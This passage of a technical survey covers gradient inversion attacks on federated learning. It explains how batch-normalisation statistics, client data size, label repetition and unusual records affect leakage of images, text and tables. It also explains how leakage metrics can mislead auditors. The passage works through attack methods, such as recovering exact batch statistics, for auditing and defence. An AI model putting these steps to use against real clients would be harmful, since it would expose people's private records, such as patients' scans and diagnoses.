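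With exact statistics, a deeper network leaked more. A ResNet-50 with standard weights scored 0.584 and a ResNet-18 scored 0.693. Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the 2020 attack. Yin and colleagues attribute the greater leakage to the larger network's better features. The larger network also has more batch-normalisation layers, so the attacker has more statistics to match.

The main results assume that the client sends its exact batch statistics with the gradient. Some distributed training systems do this so that several machines can normalise with shared values, but federated learning does not require it.

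### Two hidden assumptions

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) examined what the leading attacks assumed. They found that Geiping and colleagues' code gave the attacker the exact statistics of the client's batch and its labels. The 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues and its successor, iDLG, did not need the statistics, but only because the test networks had no batch normalisation.

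The assumption about labels is weakest when a dataset has few classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, so a batch of 16 must contain repeated labels, which the label-recovery methods of the time could not handle. Reconstructions got worse when the attacker had to work out the labels and the images together.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the attack on clients that keep their batch statistics private, so the attacker knew only the averages over all the training data. Normalising the candidate images with these averages gave poor results. The attack worked better when it normalised the candidates with their own statistics and penalised differences between those statistics and the averages, as GradInversion does. This recovered a batch of 16 small photographs with some details missing. On ImageNet photographs attacked one at a time, even the best reconstruction was unrecognisable.

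For small images, the average scores changed less than these descriptions suggest. Withholding the statistics raised the average LPIPS from 0.41 to 0.49 in batches of 16, and from 0.45 to 0.48 in batches of 32. The score for the best reconstruction, which matters more than the average to the person pictured, rose more in batches of 32, from 0.18 to 0.29.

Huang and colleagues recommend using batch normalisation without sharing the batch's statistics. However, *CENSOR* (2025) still lists knowledge of those statistics among the assumptions behind effective attacks.

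### Medical images and changing statistics

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues tested clients that update their running statistics during training. They point out that earlier studies, including one on medical images, kept these statistics fixed, which is uncommon in practice.

In one simulation, nine hospitals trained a ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had a single image, so its update came from one training step on one patient's X-ray. The server received every hospital's update and running statistics.

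The 2020 attack failed even on the hospital with one image. The researchers' attack imitates how the client's running statistics change during training, and penalises candidates whose statistics differ from those the client sent. This attack produced a recognisable X-ray of the patient. The best result also needed a starting picture, made by averaging X-rays from a different public collection, because without it the anatomy did not fit together.

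The attack did not expose patients at the other eight hospitals. By the researchers' leakage score, the reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the image the attack started from. In late rounds, the reconstructions looked like real chest X-rays but matched none in the training data. More local steps made the attack less effective, partly because its estimate of the running statistics became less accurate.

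For the hospital with one image, later rounds gave more recognisable reconstructions. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that this was because the model had learned better features by then. A network trained from scratch gave less recognisable reconstructions than the pre-trained one. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that early rounds leaked most.

### Recovering the exact batch statistics

The running statistics that a client sends are a poor guide to its batch, because with a momentum of 0.1, nine tenths of each value comes from the statistics that the server sent out. Valadi and colleagues noticed that a server can remove this part, because it knows what it sent. Rearranging the update rule gives the batch mean:

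m = (new M − (1 − ρ)·old M) / ρ

Suppose the server broadcasts a running mean of 0.50 and the client returns 0.53. With a momentum of 0.1, the batch mean is (0.53 − 0.9 × 0.50) / 0.1 = 0.80. Earlier attacks would have pulled the candidate images towards 0.53.

The variance needs one more step because software usually normalises with the plain variance but stores it multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of values in the channel. If the running variance goes from 0.20 to 0.21, the same formula gives 0.30. For a channel with 64 values, the server multiplies this by 63/64 and gets about 0.295.

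The recovery is exact only if the client took one local step and the server knows the momentum. The server usually does know it, because the momentum is part of the model's settings. With two local steps, the returned mean combines two batch means:

new M = 0.81·old M + 0.09·m₁ + 0.1·m₂

In the example, a batch mean of 0.50 followed by one of 0.80 would produce a returned value of 0.53, but so would 0.80 followed by 0.53. Rounding also limits accuracy, because the formula multiplies any error in the returned value by ten. If the client rounded 0.534 to 0.53, the true batch mean was 0.84, not 0.80.

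Secure aggregation can hide a client's statistics only if it covers them. *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) describes averaging the clients' statistics as the usual practice. A server that sees only this average can recover only the average of the clients' batch means. If the clients mask their weights but not their statistics, the server can calculate each client's batch statistics exactly.

Valadi and colleagues tested the recovered statistics on a ResNet-18 with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. The reconstructions' SSIM rose from 0.030 with the ordinary running statistics to 0.054 with the exact ones. When the client withheld its statistics, the attacker used those of a similar batch of its own and reached 0.040. However, the researchers chose that batch by comparing the reconstructions with the originals, which a real attacker could not do. The result still casts doubt on whether withholding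 the statistics, as Huang and colleagues recommend, is enough by itself.

### The order of the layers, and the mode

These scores come from a pre-activation ResNet-18, which normalises values and applies the ReLU before each convolution. In the original, post-activation design, the convolution comes first, and another ReLU follows each skip connection. The two versions have the same depth and width, but Valadi and colleagues found recognisable content only in reconstructions from the pre-activation version.

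The evidence for this contrast is visual. The post-activation network's reconstructions showed nothing recognisable, but they scored 0.041 with exact statistics, higher than two of the three scores for the pre-activation network. All the scores are very low on a scale where identical images score 1.

Switching the clients to inference mode made the post-activation network leak too. Valadi and colleagues then attacked three object detectors, which find and label objects in a photograph. YOLOv8-nano and RetinaNet are convolutional, and DETR includes a transformer. Each client sent the gradient of one image, and the attacker knew the labels.

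| Model | Client in training mode | Client in inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pre-activation | Recognisable content | Not reported |
| ResNet-18, post-activation | Nothing recognisable | Recognisable content |
| YOLOv8-nano | Nothing recognisable | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet | Nothing recognisable | Nothing recognisable |
| DETR | Nothing recognisable | The two modes are identical |

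DETR's normalisation works the same way in training and evaluation modes because its batch-normalisation layers are always frozen and its transformer uses layer normalisation, which does not change between modes. YOLOv8-nano leaked only in evaluation mode, which engineers do not normally use for training, and it had random starting weights.

Valadi and colleagues describe these results as patterns, not proof of what causes leakage. The two ResNet-18 designs differ in their skip connections as well as in where they normalise, and SwinV2-T also changed the attention mechanism used in Swin-T, so neither comparison isolates the effect of normalisation. Comparing the two modes of one network is better evidence because the rest of the architecture stays the same. But RetinaNet resisted attack in inference mode, so fixed statistics do not always make a model leak. The detector results also come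 from one image per setting.

A client that freezes its normalisation layers reveals no new statistics, but its gradient may be easier to invert. A hospital that fine-tunes a post-activation ResNet-18 with these layers frozen therefore should not rely on tests of the same network in training mode.

### A malicious server can exploit the blending

Batch normalisation hampers an honest-but-curious server, but it can help a malicious one. Wang and Li explain why SEER, the attack with a secret decoder, depends on it. Without batch normalisation, each example's gradient is independent of the others, so the server can only choose a property in advance, such as a certain range of brightness. Suppose a batch has M images and each has a 1 in M chance of falling in that range. The probability that exactly one does is

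(1 − 1/M)^(M − 1)

The chance that the server gets a single image is 50% for a batch of two and falls towards 37% for large batches. Otherwise, it gets no image or a mixture.

With batch normalisation, each value depends on how an image compares with the rest of its batch. The server can therefore train the model to pick out the darkest image, and nearly every batch has exactly one. This argument is theoretical, and Wang and Li did not test it by changing a network's layers and repeating the attack.

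### Layer and group normalisation

The main alternatives to batch normalisation normalise each example separately. *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) explains that group normalisation divides an example's channels into groups and computes a mean and variance for each group. This becomes layer normalisation, which most transformers use, when there is a single group, and instance normalisation when each channel is its own group.

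None of these layers stores running statistics, so the client has none to send, and the layers behave the same in training and inference mode. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, note that attacks such as GradInversion need batch-normalisation layers, which practical federated models may lack for privacy or other reasons. When clients' data differ, their batch statistics also differ, and averaging these can make the shared model less accurate.

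However, these layers lack some of batch normalisation's protection. They don't mix the examples in a batch. They also don't force the bias gradient of a preceding fully connected layer to zero, so if the batch has one example, dividing that layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient can recover its input. An attacker can also estimate the missing statistics from similar data or, as GradViT does, take them from a separate convolutional network. Swin-T, the ImageNet classifier that leaked most in the tests by Valadi and colleagues, uses layer normalisation.

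Engineers can also keep batch normalisation and change how clients handle it. *Rethinking Normalization Methods in Federated Learning* (2022) describes systems in which each client keeps its batch-normalisation parameters local, and others that store no running statistics. Keeping the parameters local also withholds the gradient for γ.

### What an auditor should record

Besides the type and mode of each normalisation layer and any stored statistics that the client sends, the auditor should record:

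- the layer's position relative to the activation function and any skip connection
- which layers are frozen, since engineers may freeze some and not others
- the momentum
- whether secure aggregation covers the running statistics
- whether the client sends γ and β or keeps them

PyTorch's standard function for exporting a model's weights includes the running statistics, so a team may be sending them without having decided to. The auditor should therefore examine the transmitted file itself.

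If the client sends running statistics after a single step, the audit should use the exact batch values, not the running averages. If the client withholds them, the auditor should try statistics from similar data. The auditor's copy of the model must also normalise the same way as the client's. To check this, the auditor can run the client's real batch through the attack code. After a single unprotected step, the result should match the gradient the client sent almost exactly. If it doesn't, the attack may have failed only because the auditor's copy was in the wrong mode.

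## How does a client's own data change the risk?

Two clients can train the same model with the same settings and still reveal very different amounts about their records. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes) both contain greyscale images, with the same resolution and number of classes. With batches of 128 and the same network design, the peeling attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 1.7% of the digits and 72.2% of the clothes. Auditors who test with public photographs instead of a hospital's scans may therefore badly misjudge the hospital's risk.

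### Clients with few records

Suppose every client holds one record per person and makes five passes through its data in batches of 16. A clinic with 16 records takes 5 steps, while a hospital with 1,600 records takes 500. An attacker working from the clinic's update therefore has far fewer records to recover and far fewer hidden intermediate models to account for. The server can also tell which clients are small, because it uses each client's record count to weight the updates.

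The number of distinct records affects the risk even when two clients take the same number of steps. With batches of 16, a client with 16 records takes 12 steps in 12 passes, while a client with 192 records takes 12 steps in one pass, so its update depends on 12 times as many records. Repeated passes also help an attacker who knows that every pass uses the same records, as in the FedAvg attack of Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues. Near-duplicates probably have a similar effect, so the risk for a hospital with ten almost identical scans of each of 20 patients may be closer to that of a client with 20 records than to that of one with 200.

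In *Profiling Privacy Preservation Against Gradient Inversion Attacks in Tabular Federated Learning*, Osterberg Nilsson, Birr Engvall and colleagues tested attacks by an honest-but-curious server on hospital records and other tabular data. Small batches and updates from few distinct records leaked most, and larger batches reduced the leakage without eliminating it. A FedAvg client processes more data per round than a FedSGD client, so they compared models that had trained on equal amounts of client data instead of models from the same round.

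The same pattern appeared in the chest X-ray simulation with nine hospitals, where only the hospital with a single image exposed a patient.

### Repeated labels in a batch

Guo and colleagues noticed that the 2020 gradient-matching attack did worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100 when batches were large. Images in the two datasets are the same size, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a large batch has to repeat labels, while the CIFAR-100 images in the test all had different labels. When the researchers increased the number of images with the same label, the reconstructions got worse. The attacker already knew the labels, so the difficulty was in recovering the images.

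An example from the last layer shows why. Suppose an untrained network gives cat, dog and horse a probability of one third each. For a picture of a horse, the values of c are (0.33, 0.33, −0.67). A second horse picture gives the same values, so the average of the two points in the same direction as either one, with a cosine similarity of 1. If the second picture is a cat, the average is (−0.17, 0.33, −0.17), and its similarity to the horse's values is 0.5.

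Guo and colleagues measured the similarity between one image's whole gradient and its batch's whole gradient. It was −0.03 when no other image in the batch had the same label, 0.74 with two images of the same class, 0.90 with three and 0.95 with four. When the gradients are this similar, a search can closely match the batch's gradient without assigning each detail to the correct image.

This protection applies to gradient matching but not to the peeling attack, which finds each record's label separately and is unaffected by duplicates elsewhere in the batch. Repeated labels can also reveal private information. If every label in a client's batch is "cancer", whoever runs the server learns the diagnosis of everyone in it, even if they cannot reconstruct any scans.

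### Class imbalance

A client whose records mostly belong to one class has many repeated labels, so the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that imbalance should hamper an attacker. An earlier study, *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), suggests the opposite. It estimated the mutual information between a batch and its gradient, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if the two are unrelated.

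They trained a neural network to give high scores to real pairs of a batch and its gradient, and low scores to mismatched pairs. If T is the score, the mutual information is at least

average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

The better the network tells the two kinds of pair apart, the higher this estimate is. Liu and colleagues wanted each client to run such a check before sending an update, so it could hold back a risky one.

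The method was applied to a logistic regression that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With batches of three records, the gradient contained more information about the records when the client's data were more unbalanced.

Liu and colleagues did not establish why, but one possible reason is that the rare class produces much larger gradients. In logistic regression, c is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for high earners and 0 for everyone else. Suppose high earners are rare and the model gives everyone a probability of 0.1. Then c is 0.1 for a low earner and −0.9 for a high earner. In a batch with two low earners aged 30 and 40 and a high earner aged 60, the gradient for the age weight is 3 + 4 − 54 = −47, and the bias gradient is −0.7. Dividing the age gradient by the bias gradient gives 67, which is fairly close to the high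 earner's age. If the model had learned from balanced data and predicted 0.5 for everyone, the result would be 10, which is far from all three ages.

The study is weak evidence that imbalance makes attacks more successful. Liu and colleagues checked their estimate against a gradient-matching attack, but they varied only the batch size and the amount of added noise, and did not attack the unbalanced data. They also defined the attack's error as the variation among five reconstructions from different starting points, so five identical wrong reconstructions would have counted as zero error.

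Both findings can be true, because a gradient may contain more information and still be harder to search. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that label imbalance lowers or raises the risk without testing the client's own mix of labels.

### Unusual records

The peeling experiment recovered 61 of 256 examples, mostly unusual ones. To see why, suppose age is the only feature and a batch contains patients aged 35, 38, 41 and 87. A neuron can respond to everyone above some threshold or to everyone below it. One that responds above 60 isolates the 87-year-old. No threshold isolates the 38-year-old, because the batch has both younger and older patients. Once the attacker has recovered and subtracted the two oldest patients, a neuron that responds above 37 isolates the 38-year-old.

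Records with many features work in a similar way. A neuron's response to a record is its response to the average record plus a part that depends on how the record differs from the average. If the response to the average record is far below zero, the neuron activates only for the few records that differ a lot from the average in the direction that raises its response. Peeling starts with these rarely active neurons.

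Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi give each record a score for how atypical it is:

atypicality = Σ 1/p

The sum runs over the neurons that the record activates, and p is the share of the batch that activates each neuron. In a batch of 100, a record that activates three neurons, each activated by half the batch, scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A record that activates only one neuron, which no other record activates, scores 100.

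The 61 recovered examples were concentrated among those with the highest scores. This is partly true by definition, because a record scores high by activating neurons that few others activate, and peeling needs those neurons. Better evidence is that, in a batch of ImageNet photographs, the ones that activated the rarest neurons were visibly darker and stranger than the rest. The network had ordinary random starting weights, so the server did not have to tamper with it to expose these records first.

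The score depends on the other records in the batch. An 87-year-old stands out at a sports clinic but not on a geriatric ward, so the same person could be exposed in one client's data and hidden in another's.

An average recovery rate can hide a high risk to people with unusual records. Suppose an auditor tests the records of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a rare disease. The attack recovers 18 of those 20 records and 2 of the other 980. The overall recovery rate is only 2%, but the rate for patients with the rare disease is 90%. The auditor should therefore report results for unusual groups separately, along with the worst individual cases.

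Which records are most exposed also depends on the attack. Generative attacks do worse on unusual images, so a hospital's most unusual scan might be the safest from them but the first to be recovered by peeling.

### Attributes that a whole batch shares

Larger batches generally make individual records harder to recover, but they can make it easier to learn something that all the records have in common. Suppose one entry of the gradient is positive on average for women and negative on average for men. Four women contribute 6, −3, 4 and −3, and four men contribute 3, −6, 2 and −3. The sign of a single value doesn't distinguish the groups, since each group has two positive and two negative values. But the women's values average 1 and the men's average −1, so the sign of the average does.

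Averaging reduces individual variation, which pushes some values up and others down, but preserves the common signal, which pushes every value the same way. If the signal is 1 and individual values vary around it with a standard deviation of 4, the average over n records has a standard deviation of 4/√n. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, an attacker who guesses from the sign of the average is right 60% of the time with one record, 84% with 16 and 98% with 64.

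*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tables, speech and photographs. As in the property-inference attack of Melis and colleagues, the attacker trains a classifier on gradients from similar records (typically 1,000) whose sensitive attribute the attacker knows. An attacker who sees several rounds combines the evidence from all of them.

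The table gives results for attackers who observed several rounds.

| What the attacker infers | Data | Batch size | AUC (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, when the model uses it as an input | Census records | 16 | 0.999 |
| Gender, after its removal from the inputs | Census records | 16 | 0.992 |
| Which of six ranges contains the share of one gender | Census records | 128 | 0.885 |
| Which of five people the batch came from | Celebrity photographs | 8 | 0.894 |

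Deleting the gender column hardly helped, because other columns are related to gender. In the second attack, an attacker with only 100 similar records still reached an AUC of 0.92. In recordings by actors, gender had almost no correlation with the emotion the model was learning to recognise, yet the attack inferred gender with an AUC of 0.90.

All four kinds of inference improved as the batch grew. The reason is slightly different for the third attack because the batch contains both men and women. If a quarter of the batch are women, there are 4 women in a batch of 16 and 32 in a batch of 128. In the larger batch, that number differs more from what other proportions would give, so the proportion is easier to detect. The attack reveals the proportion of women but not which people are women.

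The last row shows how differences between clients can identify them. A client whose data are unlike everyone else's produces distinctive updates, so removing the sender's name from an update may not make it anonymous. This effect varies with the data. With the actors' recordings, the AUC for identifying the speaker was only 0.68. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because features chosen for recognising emotions carry little information about identity.

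For the first two attacks, Li and colleagues built each batch from people of the same gender. This is realistic for a phone whose records all concern its owner, but not for most general hospitals. A maternity ward's records also share a gender, but an attacker would already know that. The risk is greatest when the records share something outsiders don't know, such as a phone owner's illness. The researchers also gave the attacker the gradient of a single batch, so their results do not show how well the attacks would work after many local steps.

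Secure aggregation can mix clients who have an attribute with clients who lack it, which hides whether any one client has it. It gives no such protection if all the clients in the sum share the attribute.

### Images

A reconstruction can resemble the original photograph but lose important details. Du and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures of clocks and recovered the clocks' outlines, but not the times they showed. In pictures with printed words or numbers, the attacks recovered only the background. This happened both when the attack searched over pixels with access to the batch-normalisation statistics and when it searched using a generator.

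Du and colleagues give two reasons why the reconstructed clock shows the wrong time. A classifier's gradient mostly reflects the features that distinguish one class from another, and the time on a clock doesn't help distinguish it from other objects. The generator has also learned what clocks generally look like, so it fills in a plausible face.

If this holds for medical images, gradient matching might reveal the shape of a patient's chest but not a name printed in the corner of the X-ray. But the evidence is a few example pictures, and it applies only to the two kinds of search. An analytic attack that recovers every pixel exactly would recover the name too. An auditor should look at the sensitive details themselves, because a similarity score for the whole picture can be good even if those details are missing, or poor even if they are legible.

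### Text

Most of the modern image classifiers that Valadi and colleagues tested leaked nothing recognisable, even from a single photograph. Text can be more exposed because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can test whether each token in the vocabulary fits the gradient, instead of gradually adjusting thousands of pixel values.

*DAGER* (2024) describes such an attack for an honest-but-curious server. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The weight gradients of the first attention layer, which relates the tokens to one another, consist of weighted sums of the embeddings in the batch. Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the batch contains only the tokens (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these, the third number equals the sum of the first two. The attacker can find this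 rule from the gradient and check each token in the vocabulary against it. A token with the embedding (1, 1, 0) breaks the rule, so it was not in the batch.

The attack uses the same kind of check to assemble the tokens into sentences. It recovered complete batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, and the attacker needed no similar text. Earlier attacks could recover only small batches of short texts, and only approximately.

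The check fails if the batch contains too many tokens. In the example, three sufficiently different embeddings can produce every possible list of three numbers, so no rule remains and every token passes. According to *SOMP* (2026), *DAGER* becomes unstable for this reason when a batch combines many texts or long ones. The basic version of BERT uses embeddings of 768 numbers, so 24 texts of 32 tokens each could reach the limit. Models with longer embeddings can leak larger batches. A client with long documents is therefore better protected against this attack than one with short messages.

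A malicious server can also separate the tokens by adding a layer immediately after the model looks up the embeddings. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026), the server does this and then uses division to recover the embeddings one by one. Each token counts as a separate example, so a batch of 256 sequences contained 8,192 examples. Some of them fell in the same part of the added layer, where division returned a blend of their embeddings. The clients had no defences, and the researchers expect much lower leakage in typical deployments.

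Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that earlier tests of text attacks computed the client's gradient in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout, although clients train with dropout on. They corrected this and repeated LAMP, a gradient-matching attack that also uses a language model to put the recovered words in a plausible order. They scored the overlap in individual words between the recovered and original text from 0 to 100. With a common dropout rate of 10%, the score for the attack on BERT fell from 90 to 80 on the least affected of four examples and from 74 to 33 on the most affected.

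The attack did even worse when the server received the change in the weights instead of the gradient. For one short film review, the score fell from 100 to 20. Local training may not be the only cause, and the optimiser or the attack's settings may explain part of the drop. If a client takes one plain gradient step on one sentence, the change in the weights is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so a server that knows the rate can recover the gradient.

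Wang and Li conclude that these attacks pose little threat to large language models in ordinary federated learning. Their experiments support this for LAMP, but they did not test *DAGER*, which does not search for a matching gradient as LAMP does. An auditor of a language model should run both kinds of attack with the client's real dropout rate. Even a jumbled reconstruction can do harm, because a name and a diagnosis in the wrong order still reveal who is ill.

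### Tables

An attacker can recognize a face in a blurred picture, but cannot tell by looking whether a recovered row such as "52, female, diabetic" is right. This may make tables seem safer than they are. An attack designed for tables recovered a quarter of the private data with well over 90% accuracy in batches of 128. It also estimates which values are reliable, so the attacker can discard the rest. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes an attack that can certify whole rows as correct.

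An attacker can guess most values in some tables without any gradient. Suppose a hospital's table has 100 columns for different diagnoses, and each patient has three of them. An attacker who fills in "no" everywhere gets 97% of the values right without recovering any diagnosis or complete record. Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues found that average accuracy can overstate the recovery of complete records in tables where most entries are empty or zero. They therefore also count exact matches and compare the attack with a baseline. They also report numerical and categorical columns separately, because an attack can recover one type well and the other poorly.

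The way a model represents a table also affects the risk. Many models use one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as blood group into a list of zeros with a single 1. Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues found these models consistently easier to invert than FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables. Leakage also varied considerably among simple fully connected networks with different widths, depths and activation functions.

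## How is leakage measured?

For images, most studies measure leakage by scoring how similar a reconstruction is to the original. These scores are useful for comparing attacks, but they can be misleading about privacy.

### Four scores for images

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. PSNR expresses the same error in decibels. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the formula is

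PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB, so each extra 10 dB means a tenth of the MSE. At 20 dB, a typical pixel is off by 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

SSIM and LPIPS look beyond single pixels. LPIPS does so by comparing the features that a pre-trained neural network extracts from the two images.

| Score | What it compares | Range | Closer to the original |
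|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Pixel values | 0 to 1 | Lower |
| PSNR | Pixel values, in decibels | 0 dB upwards, with no limit | Higher |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | −1 to 1, rarely below 0 | Higher |
| LPIPS | Features from a neural network | 0 upwards, usually below 1 | Lower |

The ranges for MSE and PSNR apply to pixel values between 0 and 1. Some attack code rescales the pixels first, which changes both scores unless the formula accounts for the new scale.

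### What these scores miss

Suppose a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has the patient's name in one corner, in an area of 40 by 10 pixels. One attack reproduces everything perfectly except the name, which becomes an unreadable smudge with an MSE of 0.1. The name covers only 0.8% of the picture, so the MSE for the whole picture is 0.0008 and the PSNR is 31 dB, which is an excellent score. A second attack reproduces everything, including the name, but makes every pixel 0.2 too bright. It scores much worse, with an MSE of 0.04 and a PSNR of 14 dB, even though it is the only one of the two that reveals the name.

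Plain backgrounds also distort the scores. If a tenth of the pixels in a picture of a digit are white and the rest are black, an entirely black reconstruction still scores 10 dB. *LightSplit* (2026), a study of a related way of training a model across several parties, therefore also reports scores for the foreground alone when most of the image is black.

The gradient of a batch is the same whatever order the images are in, so the attack returns its reconstructions in an arbitrary order and the auditor has to decide which original to compare each one with. Choosing the most similar original is reasonable, but it raises the scores, especially when there are many originals to choose from. Any baseline should therefore be matched to the originals in the same way.

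### Do the scores agree with human judgement?

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested whether these scores rank models by privacy risk in the same order as people do. For each of five image datasets, they attacked 14 classifiers, mainly with the 2020 attack of Geiping and colleagues. Five people judged each reconstruction, and the majority view counted. For pictures of everyday objects, the judges named what they saw, usually from a list of possible classes. For faces and dogs, they saw an original image beside a reconstruction, with some pairs deliberately mismatched, and decided whether both showed the same person or breed.

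The researchers ranked the 14 models by how often people recognised the reconstructions, and again by each score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the PSNR ranking put 67 of the 91 pairs in the same order as the ranking by human recognition and 24 in the opposite order, so τ was (67 − 24)/91, or 0.47.

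| Dataset | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The table shows how well each score agrees with human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. None of the three standard scores was reliably the best. LPIPS, which researchers often prefer because it is supposed to match human perception, did worse than PSNR on faces.

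The researchers built their own score, SemSim, by training a neural network on the human judgements to place recognisable reconstructions close to the original and unrecognisable ones further away. For each dataset in the table, they trained it on the other four. Its scores also agreed well with human judgements on three attacks not used in training, with τ between 0.73 and 0.75. Sun and colleagues warn that it may do worse on images very different from its training data. A hospital would have to check it against human judgements of its own kind of scan.

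Their results for objects are weaker evidence about privacy than their results for faces. Someone who recognises a chair in a blurred picture learns only the picture's class, which a server can often read from the last layer anyway. A picture in which a person can be recognised is a more serious leak, but the face results rest on only 100 reconstructions per model. The study also compared averages for whole models, so it doesn't show how often a score is wrong for a single picture.

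Later work has tried to replace human judges with software, since people are slow and expensive. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found that researchers still had not agreed on how to define or score a reconstruction attack. They proposed a set of numerical scores and used large language models as judges.

An automatic test can count an attack as successful when it failed. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) examined 27 set-ups for attacks that try to recover a person's face from a finished model. The usual test uses a classifier to decide whether the recovered face belongs to the right person. In the worst case, the false positive rate was 99%, because the classifier accepted images that didn't capture the person's appearance. The same problem could arise with gradient inversion if the auditor used the shared model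 as the classifier, because the attack uses that model to adjust its images. An auditor should use a separate classifier and check a sample of its results by eye.

### Scores for identity

Yin and colleagues proposed image identifiability precision to measure whether a reconstruction can be traced to a particular image. A pre-trained network turns every reconstruction and every image in a pool of originals (256, for example) into a list of features. The auditor finds the original closest to each reconstruction and checks whether it is the right one. The score is the number of different originals correctly identified, divided by the size of the pool. A poor-looking reconstruction can still be matched correctly if it resembles its source more than any other image in the pool.

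Hatamizadeh and colleagues adapted this score for their simulation with nine hospitals. They searched the training and validation images of all the hospitals, and counted a match if the closest image came from the hospital under attack. The hospital with a single X-ray scored a perfect 1.0. Under this rule, a larger hospital is more likely to get a match by chance. One hospital's training data made up 512 of the roughly 2,960 images searched, so an image picked at random would come from that data about 17% of the time. An auditor who uses this version should report the chance rate for each client.

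*DiffMI* (2025), another study of attacks on finished models, compares each reconstructed face with other photographs of the same person. This shows whether the attacker could recognise the person elsewhere, not just whether the attack copied one picture. It averages the results over several face-recognition systems, including some that the attack did not use, because the system used to create an image can wrongly match it to the person.

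*Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) measures whether reconstructed faces have the right gender, race and age. Face-detection software found a face in 3% of the images from Geiping and colleagues' attack and 17% of those from Jeon and colleagues' attack, but the researchers concluded that these poor images might still contain useful clues about the person.

### Scores for text, tables and actions

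The strictest score for text is the share of passages recovered word for word. Softer scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that the reconstruction and the original have in common. These scores can be high even when the meaning has changed. Du and colleagues give the example of "The cat is on the mat" becoming "The cat is on the hat". In a medical note, "positive" might replace "negative". Scores can also be low for jumbled text that still reveals who is ill. An auditor can catch both cases by counting names, numbers and diagnoses separately.

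Perplexity, another common score for text, measures how predictable a passage is to a language model. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) points out that perplexity measures fluency, not how much private text an attack recovered. A fluent sentence that the attacker's language model made up would score well.

For tables, auditors can count correct cells, correct columns or complete rows. Numerical columns need a tolerance, such as two years for age, and the result depends on the tolerance chosen. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) warns that an average error, whether low or high, can hide the exact recovery of one sensitive value. If an attack gets a patient's age, height and weight wrong but their HIV status right, the average looks reassuring even though the attack has revealed sensitive information. The study recommends reporting success for each column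 and analysing sensitive columns separately.

Some types of model require their own leakage metric. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks agents that learn to navigate. It scores the reconstructed camera images and also reports the percentage of the agent's movements that the attacker inferred correctly.

### How much came from the gradient?

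A chest X-ray looks much like any other chest X-ray, so an attacker can get a fair score without learning anything about the patient. In the hospital simulation, the average of public X-rays that the attack started from already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the patient's real X-ray. To subtract this head start, Hatamizadeh and colleagues defined the Relative Data Leakage Value:

RDLV = (SSIM(T, I) − SSIM(T, P)) / SSIM(T, P)

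T is the training image, I is the reconstruction and P is the attacker's starting picture. If the reconstruction scores 0.50 and the starting picture scores 0.37, the value is (0.50 − 0.37) / 0.37 = 0.35. A positive value means that, by this score, the attack brought the picture closer to the training image. If the value is zero or below, the attacker would have scored at least as well by keeping the starting picture.

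A positive value doesn't prove that the attack exposed anybody. In the researchers' tests, reconstructions with an SSIM of about 0.5 were unrecognisable. Dividing by the starting score can also exaggerate small gains. An improvement from 0.05 to 0.10 gives a value of 1, almost three times as high as in the example above, although both pictures are probably noise.

The researchers suggest that a reconstruction no closer to the original than the starting picture could be considered safe. This standard seems too lenient because RDLV has the same faults as SSIM. An attack might blur the ribs but reveal a pacemaker, which few patients have. The reconstruction could then have a lower SSIM than the average X-ray, even though it shows the one detail that identifies the patient.

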